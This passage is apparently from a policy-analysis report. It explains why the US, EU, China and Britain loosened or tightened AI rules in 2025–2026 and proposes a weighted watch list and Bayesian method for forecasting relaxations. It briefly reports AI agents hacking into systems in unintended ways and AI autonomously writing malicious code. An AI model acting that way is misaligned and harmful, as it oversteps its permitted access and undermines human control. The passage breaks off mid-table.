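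The dialogue did not relax any rules or place limits on either country. But a government that cared only about winning would have little reason to help its rival avoid accidents. Bessent, who had led much of the response to Mythos, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

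The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Under its four layers of control, each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that monitoring, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee all of this. The monitoring must cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and companies should prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed a series of such hacking incidents.

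Trump presented the accord as "self-policing". Its purpose was partly political, because the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI five weeks before the midterm elections, when opposition to new data centres was spreading in both parties. The accord also gave Republican leaders a reason to put off legislation, since Johnson had already said companies should lead on safety. It included the outside evaluators Amodei had asked for, but no slowdown.

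KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that several technology leaders, including Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing.

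On 19 November Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then promised to oppose regulation that would control or stifle it, though news outlets differ on how he described that regulation. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) gives the word as "globalist", which would mean international rules. The press pool report in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (Prokerala, 2026) gives it as "robust", which would include American rules as well. In either version, he named no rule that he planned to withdraw.

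Two weeks later, on 3 December, his officials made the accord more specific in a meeting with the six signatories. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An analyst who raised the odds of deregulation after the APEC speech would have misjudged the direction of the next decision.

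### Weighing the explanations

The change of government best explains the January 2025 repeal and the Action Plan that resulted from it. It can't explain why policy changed direction in 2026, because the same president was still in office.

Security incidents explain the turn best. The testing order came after Mythos and the accord came after the agents' hacking, and each dealt with the danger that had just appeared. In terms of the race models, officials raised their estimate of the risk. The worked example suggested that such a change can outweigh a foreign shock, and the response to Mythos and Kimi K3 fits that. But incidents did not decide everything, since Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

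Of the possible causes, lobbying has the best direct evidence of influencing a single decision, because reporters established who called Trump on the morning of 21 May, but its effect was small and short-lived. The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the testing order that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed, and in September Musk joined the unsuccessful call for a slowdown. A forecast should therefore account for which people the president listens to, rather than treat "the AI industry" as a single lobby.

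Ideology explains the form of the policy better than its strictness. The Trump administration consistently avoided permanent, published rules that would bind every company. It was willing to restrict companies severely as long as it could choose the company and lift the restriction when it liked. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded in May that voluntary measures were the most the administration would accept, but the export controls disproved that 17 days later.

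Officials cited fear of China in nearly every refusal to regulate, but that fear predicts their decisions poorly. Trump cited it when he postponed the testing order, yet he signed a similar one 12 days later. The federal government loosened no rules in response to Kimi K3, the Chinese advance that should have worried him most. Fear of China may still have helped keep the new measures short and voluntary. Without it, the testing window might have stayed at 90 days.

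### Refusing rules while ahead

American officials mostly said the United States was ahead, and Trump twice used the lead as an argument against regulation. He called it very substantial in May and put it at a year or more in September, which is longer than the seven or eight months that independent estimates give. This suggests that falling behind is not the only thing that makes governments relax their rules, since a government that felt safely ahead would then be more cautious.

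The race models allow for this if the winner takes everything. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes full precautions only when its lead is as large as the winner's advantage. "Whoever wins AI, wins" implies that this advantage is as large as it can be, so even a comfortable lead would not be enough for full precautions. But in the same model, a longer lead should still bring at least some extra safety. Trump thought the lead was longer than the experts did, but he did not ask for more safety as a result. Amodei also wants America to lead, but he thinks the time this lead provides should be used for precautions.

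A simpler reading is that officials can cite competition with China against regulation whatever the state of the race. They can say that rules would waste a lead or, if the country is behind, stop it from catching up. Sacks did both within weeks. In June he warned that overregulation could end a lead of six to nine months, and in July he treated Kimi K3 as a sign that the race was slipping away. So when officials cite China, it is evidence that they dislike a rule, but not that their estimate of the lead has changed.

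A government can therefore relax regulation even when its lead isn't shrinking. An official who thinks that a rule slows development, and that the winner takes the whole prize, can want to drop the rule whether the country is ahead or behind. The events of 2026 suggest that a visible danger changes such an official's behaviour more than a comfortable lead does.

### Public opinion, Congress, the states and the courts

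Republican voters favour regulation more than Republican leaders do. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 May 2026, the day after the postponement, 79% of them wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns against extreme AI risks, so it had an interest in the result, but the wording of the questions alone would not easily explain such high numbers. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking for compulsory testing.

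The poll shows that testing is popular, but none of its published questions made voters choose between safety and speed. Many people who support testing in general might change their minds if they heard Trump's argument that it could let China catch up. To find out, pollsters would have to mention China to a random half of respondents and compare the two halves' answers.

Public opinion did not prevent the postponement in May. It seems to have mattered more as the elections approached, when Trump responded to public fears with the accord. Voters were also worried about jobs, children's education and data centres, and a politician can respond to those worries without doing anything about frontier safety.

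The Senate refused to stop the states from regulating AI, which left in place the state laws that now bind developers. But Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law either, so federal testing remains voluntary. One bill, H.R. 6356, would require some AI models to be evaluated before deployment, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act is an early attempt to address frontier risks. Until such a bill passes, the president can weaken federal arrangements without a vote in Congress, though he can't remove state laws.

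Trump's order against state AI laws did not stop New York or Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed seven months later. White House pressure did help stop the bill in Utah, a Republican state, so it may work better on states where the president's party is in power and on bills that have not yet passed.

Trump's December 2025 order did not void any state law, and a judge would have to side with the Justice Department to strike one down. But the order told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and restrict some federal broadband money for the states that have them, which could push a state to back down without a ruling. Courts can also restrain new controls. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the June action raised doubts about whether export law lets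 the government decide who may use an AI model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, which left little time for a court to settle the question.

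## Why the European Union, China and Britain loosened or held their rules

American policy changed direction in 2026 mainly after security incidents. Other governments have loosened AI rules without a sudden event, or kept their rules after one. The European Union, China and Britain show which slower causes matter and how long they take to lead to a decision.

### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

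In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness at the European Commission's request. He traced Europe's slow growth to weak productivity, and much of that weakness to its small technology sector. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Draghi called for €750 billion to €800 billion a year in extra investment. The EU's AI Act had entered into force a month before the report. On AI, Draghi saw a trade-off between strong safeguards required in advance and lighter rules that would encourage investment.

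In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause. In September Draghi called for a pause in only the high-risk rules, and on 19 November the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them.

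EU lawmakers had to finish the Digital Omnibus on AI before 2 August 2026, when most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states failed to agree in April and reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

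The table compares the main dates in the original Act with those in the final European Union text.

| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
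| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The amended *Article 113* does not change the start date of the rules for general-purpose models. In the chapter on those models, lawmakers changed only one paragraph, which covers the codes of practice that companies can sign to show how they will meet their duties. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal legal act, but it must publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

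Lawmakers also gave the Commission's AI Office more power over frontier developers. The office is now the main supervisor of AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. Its officials can inspect the company's premises, seal its records and impose daily penalties until it complies. A frontier developer gains from the postponement only if it also sells a high-risk product, such as recruitment software.

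### What caused the European delay

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but companies need standards that turn these requirements into specific tests. In the law's recitals, which set out the reasons for it, European Union lawmakers also blamed member states for being late to set up their supervisory authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also gives the unfinished standards as the main reason.

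The lack of standards explains well why lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but kept those for the most advanced models. Developers of these models can rely on a code of practice instead of standards, and most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The standards explain only part of the change. The Commission had first proposed to start the high-risk rules once the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Parliament and the member states instead agreed on a fixed timeline. Companies will therefore keep the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Lawmakers also weakened a duty unrelated to the standards. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now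 they only have to support such learning. The stated reason was the burden on companies, especially small ones, which suggests industry pressure.

Industry still got much less than it asked for. The chief executives wanted a two-year delay to both sets of rules, but the EU delayed only the high-risk rules, by 12 to 16 months. One likely reason is that the high-risk rules affect a huge number of European businesses, while the strictest duties on models bind a few developers, most of them American.

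Slow growth made European leaders more willing to listen to companies, but growth had been slow for years, so it can't explain the timing. American pressure fits the timing better. Vice President Vance criticised European regulation in Paris in February 2025, and in August Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. But Europe kept the rules that matter most to American frontier developers, so the pressure had little visible effect on the text.

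Pressure from Washington could still affect enforcement, but the effect would be hard to detect. The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and plans to use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. A year without fines would therefore fit its announced policy and would not show that it had given in to Washington.

The postponement was triggered by the start date that the Act itself set for the high-risk rules. If that date had been in 2028, lawmakers could have waited for the standards. Anyone who compared the progress of the standards with the Act's timetable could have foreseen the problem long before the Commission made its proposal.

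### The Carnegie account of Chinese policy

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argue that Chinese AI policy swings between promoting growth and asserting control. Leaders loosen controls to help companies catch up when they think China is technologically behind, and tighten them when they feel strong. Economic growth also encourages tightening, because a government can restrict companies with less risk to the economy during a boom.

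| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of around 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead, in key areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes, and a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after OpenAI released ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules for generative AI |
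| From early 2025 | At the frontier, after DeepSeek released R1 | Weak | Unsettled |

The first period fits only half of the account, because the government imposed few rules even though the economy was growing steadily. Perceived technological position therefore predicts policy better than growth does. However, a simpler explanation for the early years is that, as Singer and Sheehan acknowledge, the technology was new and regulators had not yet worked out how to control it.

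The third period is the best example of AI rules softening after a foreign breakthrough. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind. But the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, was strict at first. In April 2023 it proposed requiring developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which was practically impossible. Chinese scholars published suggestions for softening the draft, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

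ChatGPT was only one of several pressures on Beijing. The United States had restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, people were protesting against pandemic lockdowns, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Nobody can tell from this one case whether ChatGPT alone would have softened the rules. The final measures were also weaker than the draft but did not relax anything already in force, because China previously had no rules on generative AI.

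The government gave economic planners more influence in the same period. The National Development and Reform Commission, which manages economic policy, signed the final measures second, ahead of five other bodies, and in the Chinese system that order is a sign of bureaucratic power. The government also put off a general AI law and amended existing rules step by step. Singer and Sheehan cite a saying common in party circles, that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

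### Testing the account after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese leaders more confident while the economy remained weak. According to Singer and Sheehan, this was the first time since 2017 that the two conditions favored different policies, with confidence favoring tighter control of AI and the weak economy favoring looser rules. They expected tighter control but were unsure whether the economy would allow it.

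Chinese provincial officials reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers and told recruiters to leave its staff alone. Some employees handed in their passports because they knew things that could count as state secrets. These steps protect a valuable company but do little to make its models safer.

Singer and Sheehan also point to the labelling rules that China adopted in March 2025 and to its plan for digital identity cards, but regulators had published drafts of both in 2024, before R1 came out. The new confidence may have helped officials finish this work, but it can't have been the reason they started.

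The general AI law is also an uncertain test of whether confidence leads China to tighten control. If it did, a stronger China might have revived the law. China was still building on its existing rules when Singer and Sheehan published their study in July 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 continued this approach by adding an article on AI. The weak economy could explain this caution, but officials may find it easier to amend particular rules than to negotiate one large law among many ministries.

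The Chinese government sped up the use of AI without dropping its safety rules. Under its "AI+" initiative, state companies and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. Regulators also approved services faster, with 238 generative AI services filed in 2024, compared with 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan see this partly as a sign that regulators trusted companies to control political content. More companies may also have applied, so the increase is not clear evidence that regulators lowered their requirements.

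China still requires more of AI developers than the United States does in some ways, but its rules focus on information and data, as Singer points out in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. Loosening the content rules might therefore help Chinese companies move faster without changing how well they prevent loss of control.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as defence, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The draft would also restrict exports of other leading models. One threshold for restriction is 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which Kimi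 K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both reach. The restrictions could also cover a model that ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

China's commerce ministry said its proposed export controls on AI technology were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson gave the example of AI that writes and changes malicious code on its own. But the proposal exempts technology that companies have already published as open source, so anyone abroad could still download a dangerous model if its developer had released the weights. The controls also would not change domestic safety duties.

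The draft's scope suggests that China was also protecting an advantage. It covers five biomedical technologies and 12 solar technologies, and the solar ones raise no concerns about loss of control. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors noted that China has a growing advantage in these industries. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, interpreted the proposal as a response to Western demands for control over key technologies. The US government had restricted exports of two Anthropic models four months earlier.

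This fits Singer and Sheehan's idea that strength encourages control, since the draft followed a summer in which Chinese companies had narrowed the gap with American ones. It is weak evidence on whether economic weakness discourages control. The government softened the proposal with automatic licences for many open-source exports, but its motive could have been concern about growth or a wish to spread Chinese models abroad.

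Trump used the American lead as an argument against new rules, while Chinese leaders have tended to add rules when they felt secure. According to Singer and Sheehan, the event most likely to loosen Chinese rules would be an American advance that convinced Beijing it was far behind again. An American lead that impressed foreign analysts would not have this effect if Chinese leaders did not believe in it.

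### Britain's missing law

Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government had published neither a bill nor a consultation by September 2025, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributes the delay to competing priorities. A year later the government still had no bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

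British voters supported AI regulation. In a YouGov poll cited by City AM, 96% of respondents wanted audits of powerful AI systems and 90% wanted developers to need approval before training frontier models. Ministers were more concerned with growth. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary until September 2025, presented AI as a way to cut red tape and make Britain attractive to fast-growing technology companies.

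Kyle also made the decision that looks most like a relaxation when he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after R1 came out. He said in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle, 2025). The UK government (2025) linked the change to its plan for using AI to renew the economy.

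The government made clear that the renamed institute would still study loss of control. In a written statement ten days after the renaming, ministers said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute continued to test frontier models, though it still had no legal power to demand access to them. The renaming changed the emphasis of its work but did not remove any duty from developers.

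The government kept the same approach through a change of leader. In June 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer rejected both ignoring AI and removing the guardrails completely (UK government, *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, 2026). He resigned two weeks later. His successor, Andy Burnham, did not regard AI as a priority in itself, according to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*.

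### Burnham's call for human control

Burnham's view changed over the next four months. In September he told the United Nations that Britain was ready to lead work on AI standards. His office said it expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times article *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. Britain had no law to enforce this. Burnham had given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table, but in October the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go, according to Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

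Two events in November pushed Burnham further. A cyberattack forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. The AI Security Institute also wrote to him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this was highly uncertain, and that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

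On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and beneficial use, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

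The cyberattack helps explain the urgency of the speech, but Burnham had been moving in this direction since September. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Both events pushed against loosening the rules, but neither had led to a new rule by early December.

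Burnham's plan may even postpone a domestic AI law. The government wants international agreement before it introduces one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, so a bill that waited for their agreement could hardly reach Parliament before the end of that year. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

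### Speed and cause compared

| Government | Main cause | Form of change | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, 2024–2026 | Unfinished standards and a fixed deadline, with slow growth and industry pressure behind them | Postponed high-risk rules but kept frontier duties | 14 months from the Draghi report to a proposal, then 8 months to a law |
| China, 2022–2023 | Fear of falling behind, a weak economy and lobbying | Softened a draft before adopting it | 8 months from ChatGPT to the final measures |
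| China, 2025–2026 | Greater technological confidence, and possibly trade rivalry | Tightened control of staff and proposed export controls | Within months for DeepSeek, 21 months from R1 to the draft controls |
| Britain, 2024–2026 | Priority for growth, then concern about AI attacks and loss of control | Left a promised law unwritten, then sought an international agreement | 29 months without a bill, but a speech within about a week of the cyberattack |

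A forecast that considered only shocks, such as a war, an accident or a foreign breakthrough, would have missed the European postponement, which needed none of these. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a shock in the coming year and a 30% chance that a shock would lead a government to loosen its rules. The probability of loosening through a shock is then 6%. If the government also has a 10% chance of loosening its rules in a year without a shock, that adds 8 percentage points (10% of the remaining 80%), for a total of 14%. When shocks are rare, a forecast that counts only them can leave out much of the probability that a government will loosen its rules.

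The same forecast could also predict relaxations that do not happen. Neither the EU nor China dropped a frontier safety duty in response to R1, and Britain had no such duty. Slow causes did not remove such a duty either. They affected rules that burdened many domestic companies, drafts that had not been adopted, and a law that had not been written. An analyst should therefore estimate separately for each rule how likely it is to be relaxed without a shock, and give a lower figure for duties that bind only a few foreign developers.

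Europe's next test is the August 2027 deadline for older frontier models to comply with its rules. Developers that are not ready can ask for more time even if China has not released a better model.

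## Choosing indicators and estimating the chance of a change

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies kept lists of steps the Soviet Union would probably take before an attack, such as calling up reservists or moving ammunition to a border. Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) explains how analysts built and used these lists. Grabo worked on strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, and her book began as a classified textbook.

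The method suits AI policy because relaxing regulation also takes preparation. Someone has to draft a text, find the legal authority and win over the people who could block it, and some of this work becomes public.

Grabo's lists of indicators combined general logic with knowledge of the particular country and of its behaviour in its last real crisis. Logically, a government lifting an AI safety duty needs a legal act or an instruction not to enforce the duty. Which steps to watch for depends on the country, since an American president can revoke an executive order alone, while the European Union needs its Parliament and member states to agree to change a law. The decisions these governments made in 2025 and 2026 show how they behave in practice.

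### What makes a sign useful

According to Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a training presentation for analysts, a good indicator is observable, valid (it bears on the outcome), reliable (different people would record it in the same way), stable (it keeps its meaning over time) and unique (it points to only one outcome). A draft order that deletes the early-access period meets all five criteria, while "a hostile mood in Washington" fails most of them.

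Uniqueness is the hardest quality to achieve, and the likelihood ratio measures it. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the former CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If they are twice as likely to move there when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2. An indicator with a ratio of 1 gives the analyst no reason to change the estimate, however alarming it looks.

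Pherson Associates recommend rating each sign against every plausible outcome and dropping signs that fit several of them. The next table does this for four signs, and its ratings are judgements.

| Sign | Relaxation | Acceleration only | Tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order that deletes a testing duty | Likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Money for government data centres | Likely | Very likely | Possible |
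| Security clearances for laboratory staff | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Speech about beating China | Very likely | Very likely | Likely |

Only the draft order separates a relaxation from the alternatives.

A useful sign also comes early, though it is hard to say how early. American agencies once sorted their signs into long-, medium- and short-range ones, but stopped because the labels misled people. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, but in 1956 the Soviet Union took only days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt. Warning times in AI policy vary as much. The European Union took eight months to turn its proposed postponement into law, while Trump signed his testing order 11 days after Politico published the draft.

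Grabo warns that even a major crisis produces only a fraction of the signs on a long list, and that analysts detect fewer still. She adds that merely ticking off items "has never produced warning". An analyst should therefore not wait for most of the signs to appear or rely on a count of them, because one legal text can be stronger evidence than ten speeches.

### A watch list for relaxation

The table starts with the signs that deserve the most weight. The lead times are rough guesses from the few cases available.

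| Sign | Weight | Where to look | Likely lead time | Usual false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order or bill that removes a safety duty | High | Leaked texts, committee agendas | Days to 8 months | A draft that its sponsors abandon |
| Incoming government's promise to repeal a named rule | High | Party platforms, transition plans | 2 to 6 months | A promise that needs a legislature's consent |
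| Shorter review or early-access period | High | Successive drafts, agency guidance | Days to weeks | More staff doing the same tests faster |
| Requests to waive safety tests | High | Procurement records, oversight hearings | Days to weeks | Waivers of hiring or contracting rules |
| Proposal to postpone a deadline | Medium | Official journals, legislative calendars | 3 to 12 months | Delay to rules that don't cover frontier models |
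| Emergency powers over AI companies | Medium | Proclamations, defence-production orders | Hours to weeks | Powers that restrict a company |
| Cut to a testing body's budget | Medium | Budget requests, spending bills | 3 to 12 months | Savings across the whole government |
| Departures at a testing body | Low | Staff pages, press reports | Weeks to months | Better pay in industry |
| Withdrawal from safety talks with a rival | Low | Summit statements, official calendars | Weeks to months | Bargaining over trade |
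| Fall in the official estimate of the lead | Low | Testing bodies, testimony to legislators | Weeks to months | A new model that stands out only briefly |
| State purchases of computing power | Low | Contract notices, permits for military land | 6 to 24 months | Faster development under the same rules |
| New secrecy around laboratories | Low | Fewer papers, travel limits, clearances | Months to years | Protection against theft |
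| Speeches against regulation | Very low | Transcripts, interviews | Unpredictable | Speeches with no legal act behind them |

Speeches come last because governments make them whether or not they later relax regulation. Zlotnick describes the same problem with a big power that threatens a small neighbour. Troop movements towards the border look like strong evidence of a coming invasion, but a power that only wants to frighten its neighbour would move troops too. If previous threats have already ruled out a peaceful explanation, the likelihood ratio for the troop movements falls to about 1.

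In 2026, US President Trump spoke against slowing or regulating AI on 21 May, 13 September and 19 November. Each time, his administration added a voluntary control within 16 days: the testing order, the White House Accord and then the accord's deadlines. An analyst who raised the odds of a relaxation after each speech would have been wrong three times. As a starting point, an analyst could multiply the odds by 3 or more after a legal act, by 1.5 to 2 after a budget or staffing decision, and by no more than 1.2 after a speech.

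Several of the weaker signs have already produced false alarms. In early 2026, during a contract dispute, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he could use the Defense Production Act against it, a law that lets the government direct private companies. He was pressing one company to drop its own limits, and no public rule changed. Air University reports his promise, in a January speech, of data centres on military land alongside his attack on barriers to testing. The data centres would speed up development without relaxing any rule, so an analyst should log the two separately.

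### Reading an estimate of the lead

NIST, the parent body of the Commerce Department's testing centre, says the AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. The centre's figures are therefore the closest thing to an official American estimate.

CAISI's estimate of eight months measures how long ago American models were at DeepSeek's level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The lead in the strict sense is the forward-looking gap, the time the follower still needs to catch up. Estimating it requires a forecast, because it depends on chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research. By CAISI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. A follower that was speeding up might reach GPT-5.5's level in less than eight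 months, and one short of chips might need longer.

Press verdicts are much less reliable. On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), a headline based on strong results in coding and text rankings. Six days later, British and American testers reported results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to NIST, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, and the strongest American models completed 28.5. The headline could still have influenced politicians, so it belongs in the log as a sign of what they may believe.

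If the testing centre does not start publishing again, analysts will have to rely more on estimates from companies and politicians with an interest in the answer.

### Signs that point the other way

A list that contains only signs of relaxation can only raise the estimate. An analyst should track signs of tightening just as carefully and grade them the same way, giving laws and money more weight than promises.

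- **More money or a legal basis for testing.** A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the testing centre into law and give it $20 million a year, twice its current budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, agreed that it could use more.
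- **Deadlines met on time.** The next ones are the accord's deadlines at the end of December 2026 and January 2027, and the start of the New York and Illinois laws in between.
- **A call for legislation from inside the government.** On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* says the group should report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Clayton has said it will consider what Congress could do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.
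- **Enforcement.** A first fine or a formal order from the EU's AI Office would be strong evidence against a quiet relaxation there.
- **A serious incident.** The attack on Hugging Face and the release of Mythos both came before new American controls.

### Testing the list on past decisions

In a back-test, the tester works out what an analyst could have concluded before a decision, using only information that was public then. Zlotnick adds that the tester should look up how people interpreted the evidence at the time, because later knowledge changes how strong it seems.

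One example of a relaxation is Trump's repeal of Biden's safety order on 20 January 2025. By the end of 2024, Trump had won the election on a platform that promised the repeal, and a Brookings scholar expected him to carry it out. Most of the table would have been of little help to an analyst making a forecast then, because a president can revoke an order without a bill, a budget or a waiver.

An analyst who treated the platform as just another speech and gave it a ratio of 1.2 would have raised a 10% starting estimate to only 12%. A ratio of 20 would have raised it to 69%. Such a high ratio is easy to choose now that the outcome is known, so a fairer way to set it would be to count how often earlier presidents kept promises to revoke particular orders. But the case justifies an exception to the low grade for rhetoric. A written promise to repeal a named rule deserves a high weight when its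 maker is about to gain the power to repeal that rule alone.

The testing order of 2 June 2026 is the example of tightening. On 22 May, an analyst would have known about Mythos, the emergency meeting with bank chiefs and the agreements by Google, Microsoft and xAI to let the government test early models. Politico had also published the draft order. This evidence pointed towards tightening, but Trump had just called off the signing, saying the order might endanger the American lead.

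Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave another explanation, citing people who said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Suppose the analyst had put the chance of an order by the end of June at 60% before the postponement. Treating the postponement as a setback with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 would have lowered this to 43%. Treating Trump's remarks as settled policy, with a ratio of 0.1, would have lowered it to 13%. Neither forecast was good, but the one that gave the remarks less weight would have been closer, because the order came 11 days later.

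Two hits would provide little evidence about false alarms, so a back-test should also include a period when no rule changed. July 2026 is a good choice. That month, Kimi K3 came out, Sacks warned that regulation could lose the race, and the testing centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that his predecessor had lasted four days before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. If the analyst had given the model, the warning and the resignation a likelihood ratio of 2 each, a 10% estimate would have risen to 47%. With ratios of 1.2, 1.2 and 1.5, and 0.6 for Obernolte's bill, it would have risen to only about 13%. The administration finished its testing framework in early August.

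These tests can't prove that the list works, because the list draws on the same decisions. A fair test needs cases that its author did not know about, so the first one will come from the forecasts that analysts write down from now on.

### A worked forecast

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An analyst wants to estimate the chance that within a year the White House will shorten or abolish the 30 days of voluntary early access to new frontier models. The analyst's starting estimate, called the prior, is 10%.

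It helps to work in odds. A probability of 10% means one chance in favour for every nine against, or odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities that Zlotnick tested at the CIA, then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose three things happen in the following months.

| Event | Chance if the change is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
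|---|---|---|---|
| A leaked draft order cuts the 30 days to 14 | 30% | 10% | 3 |
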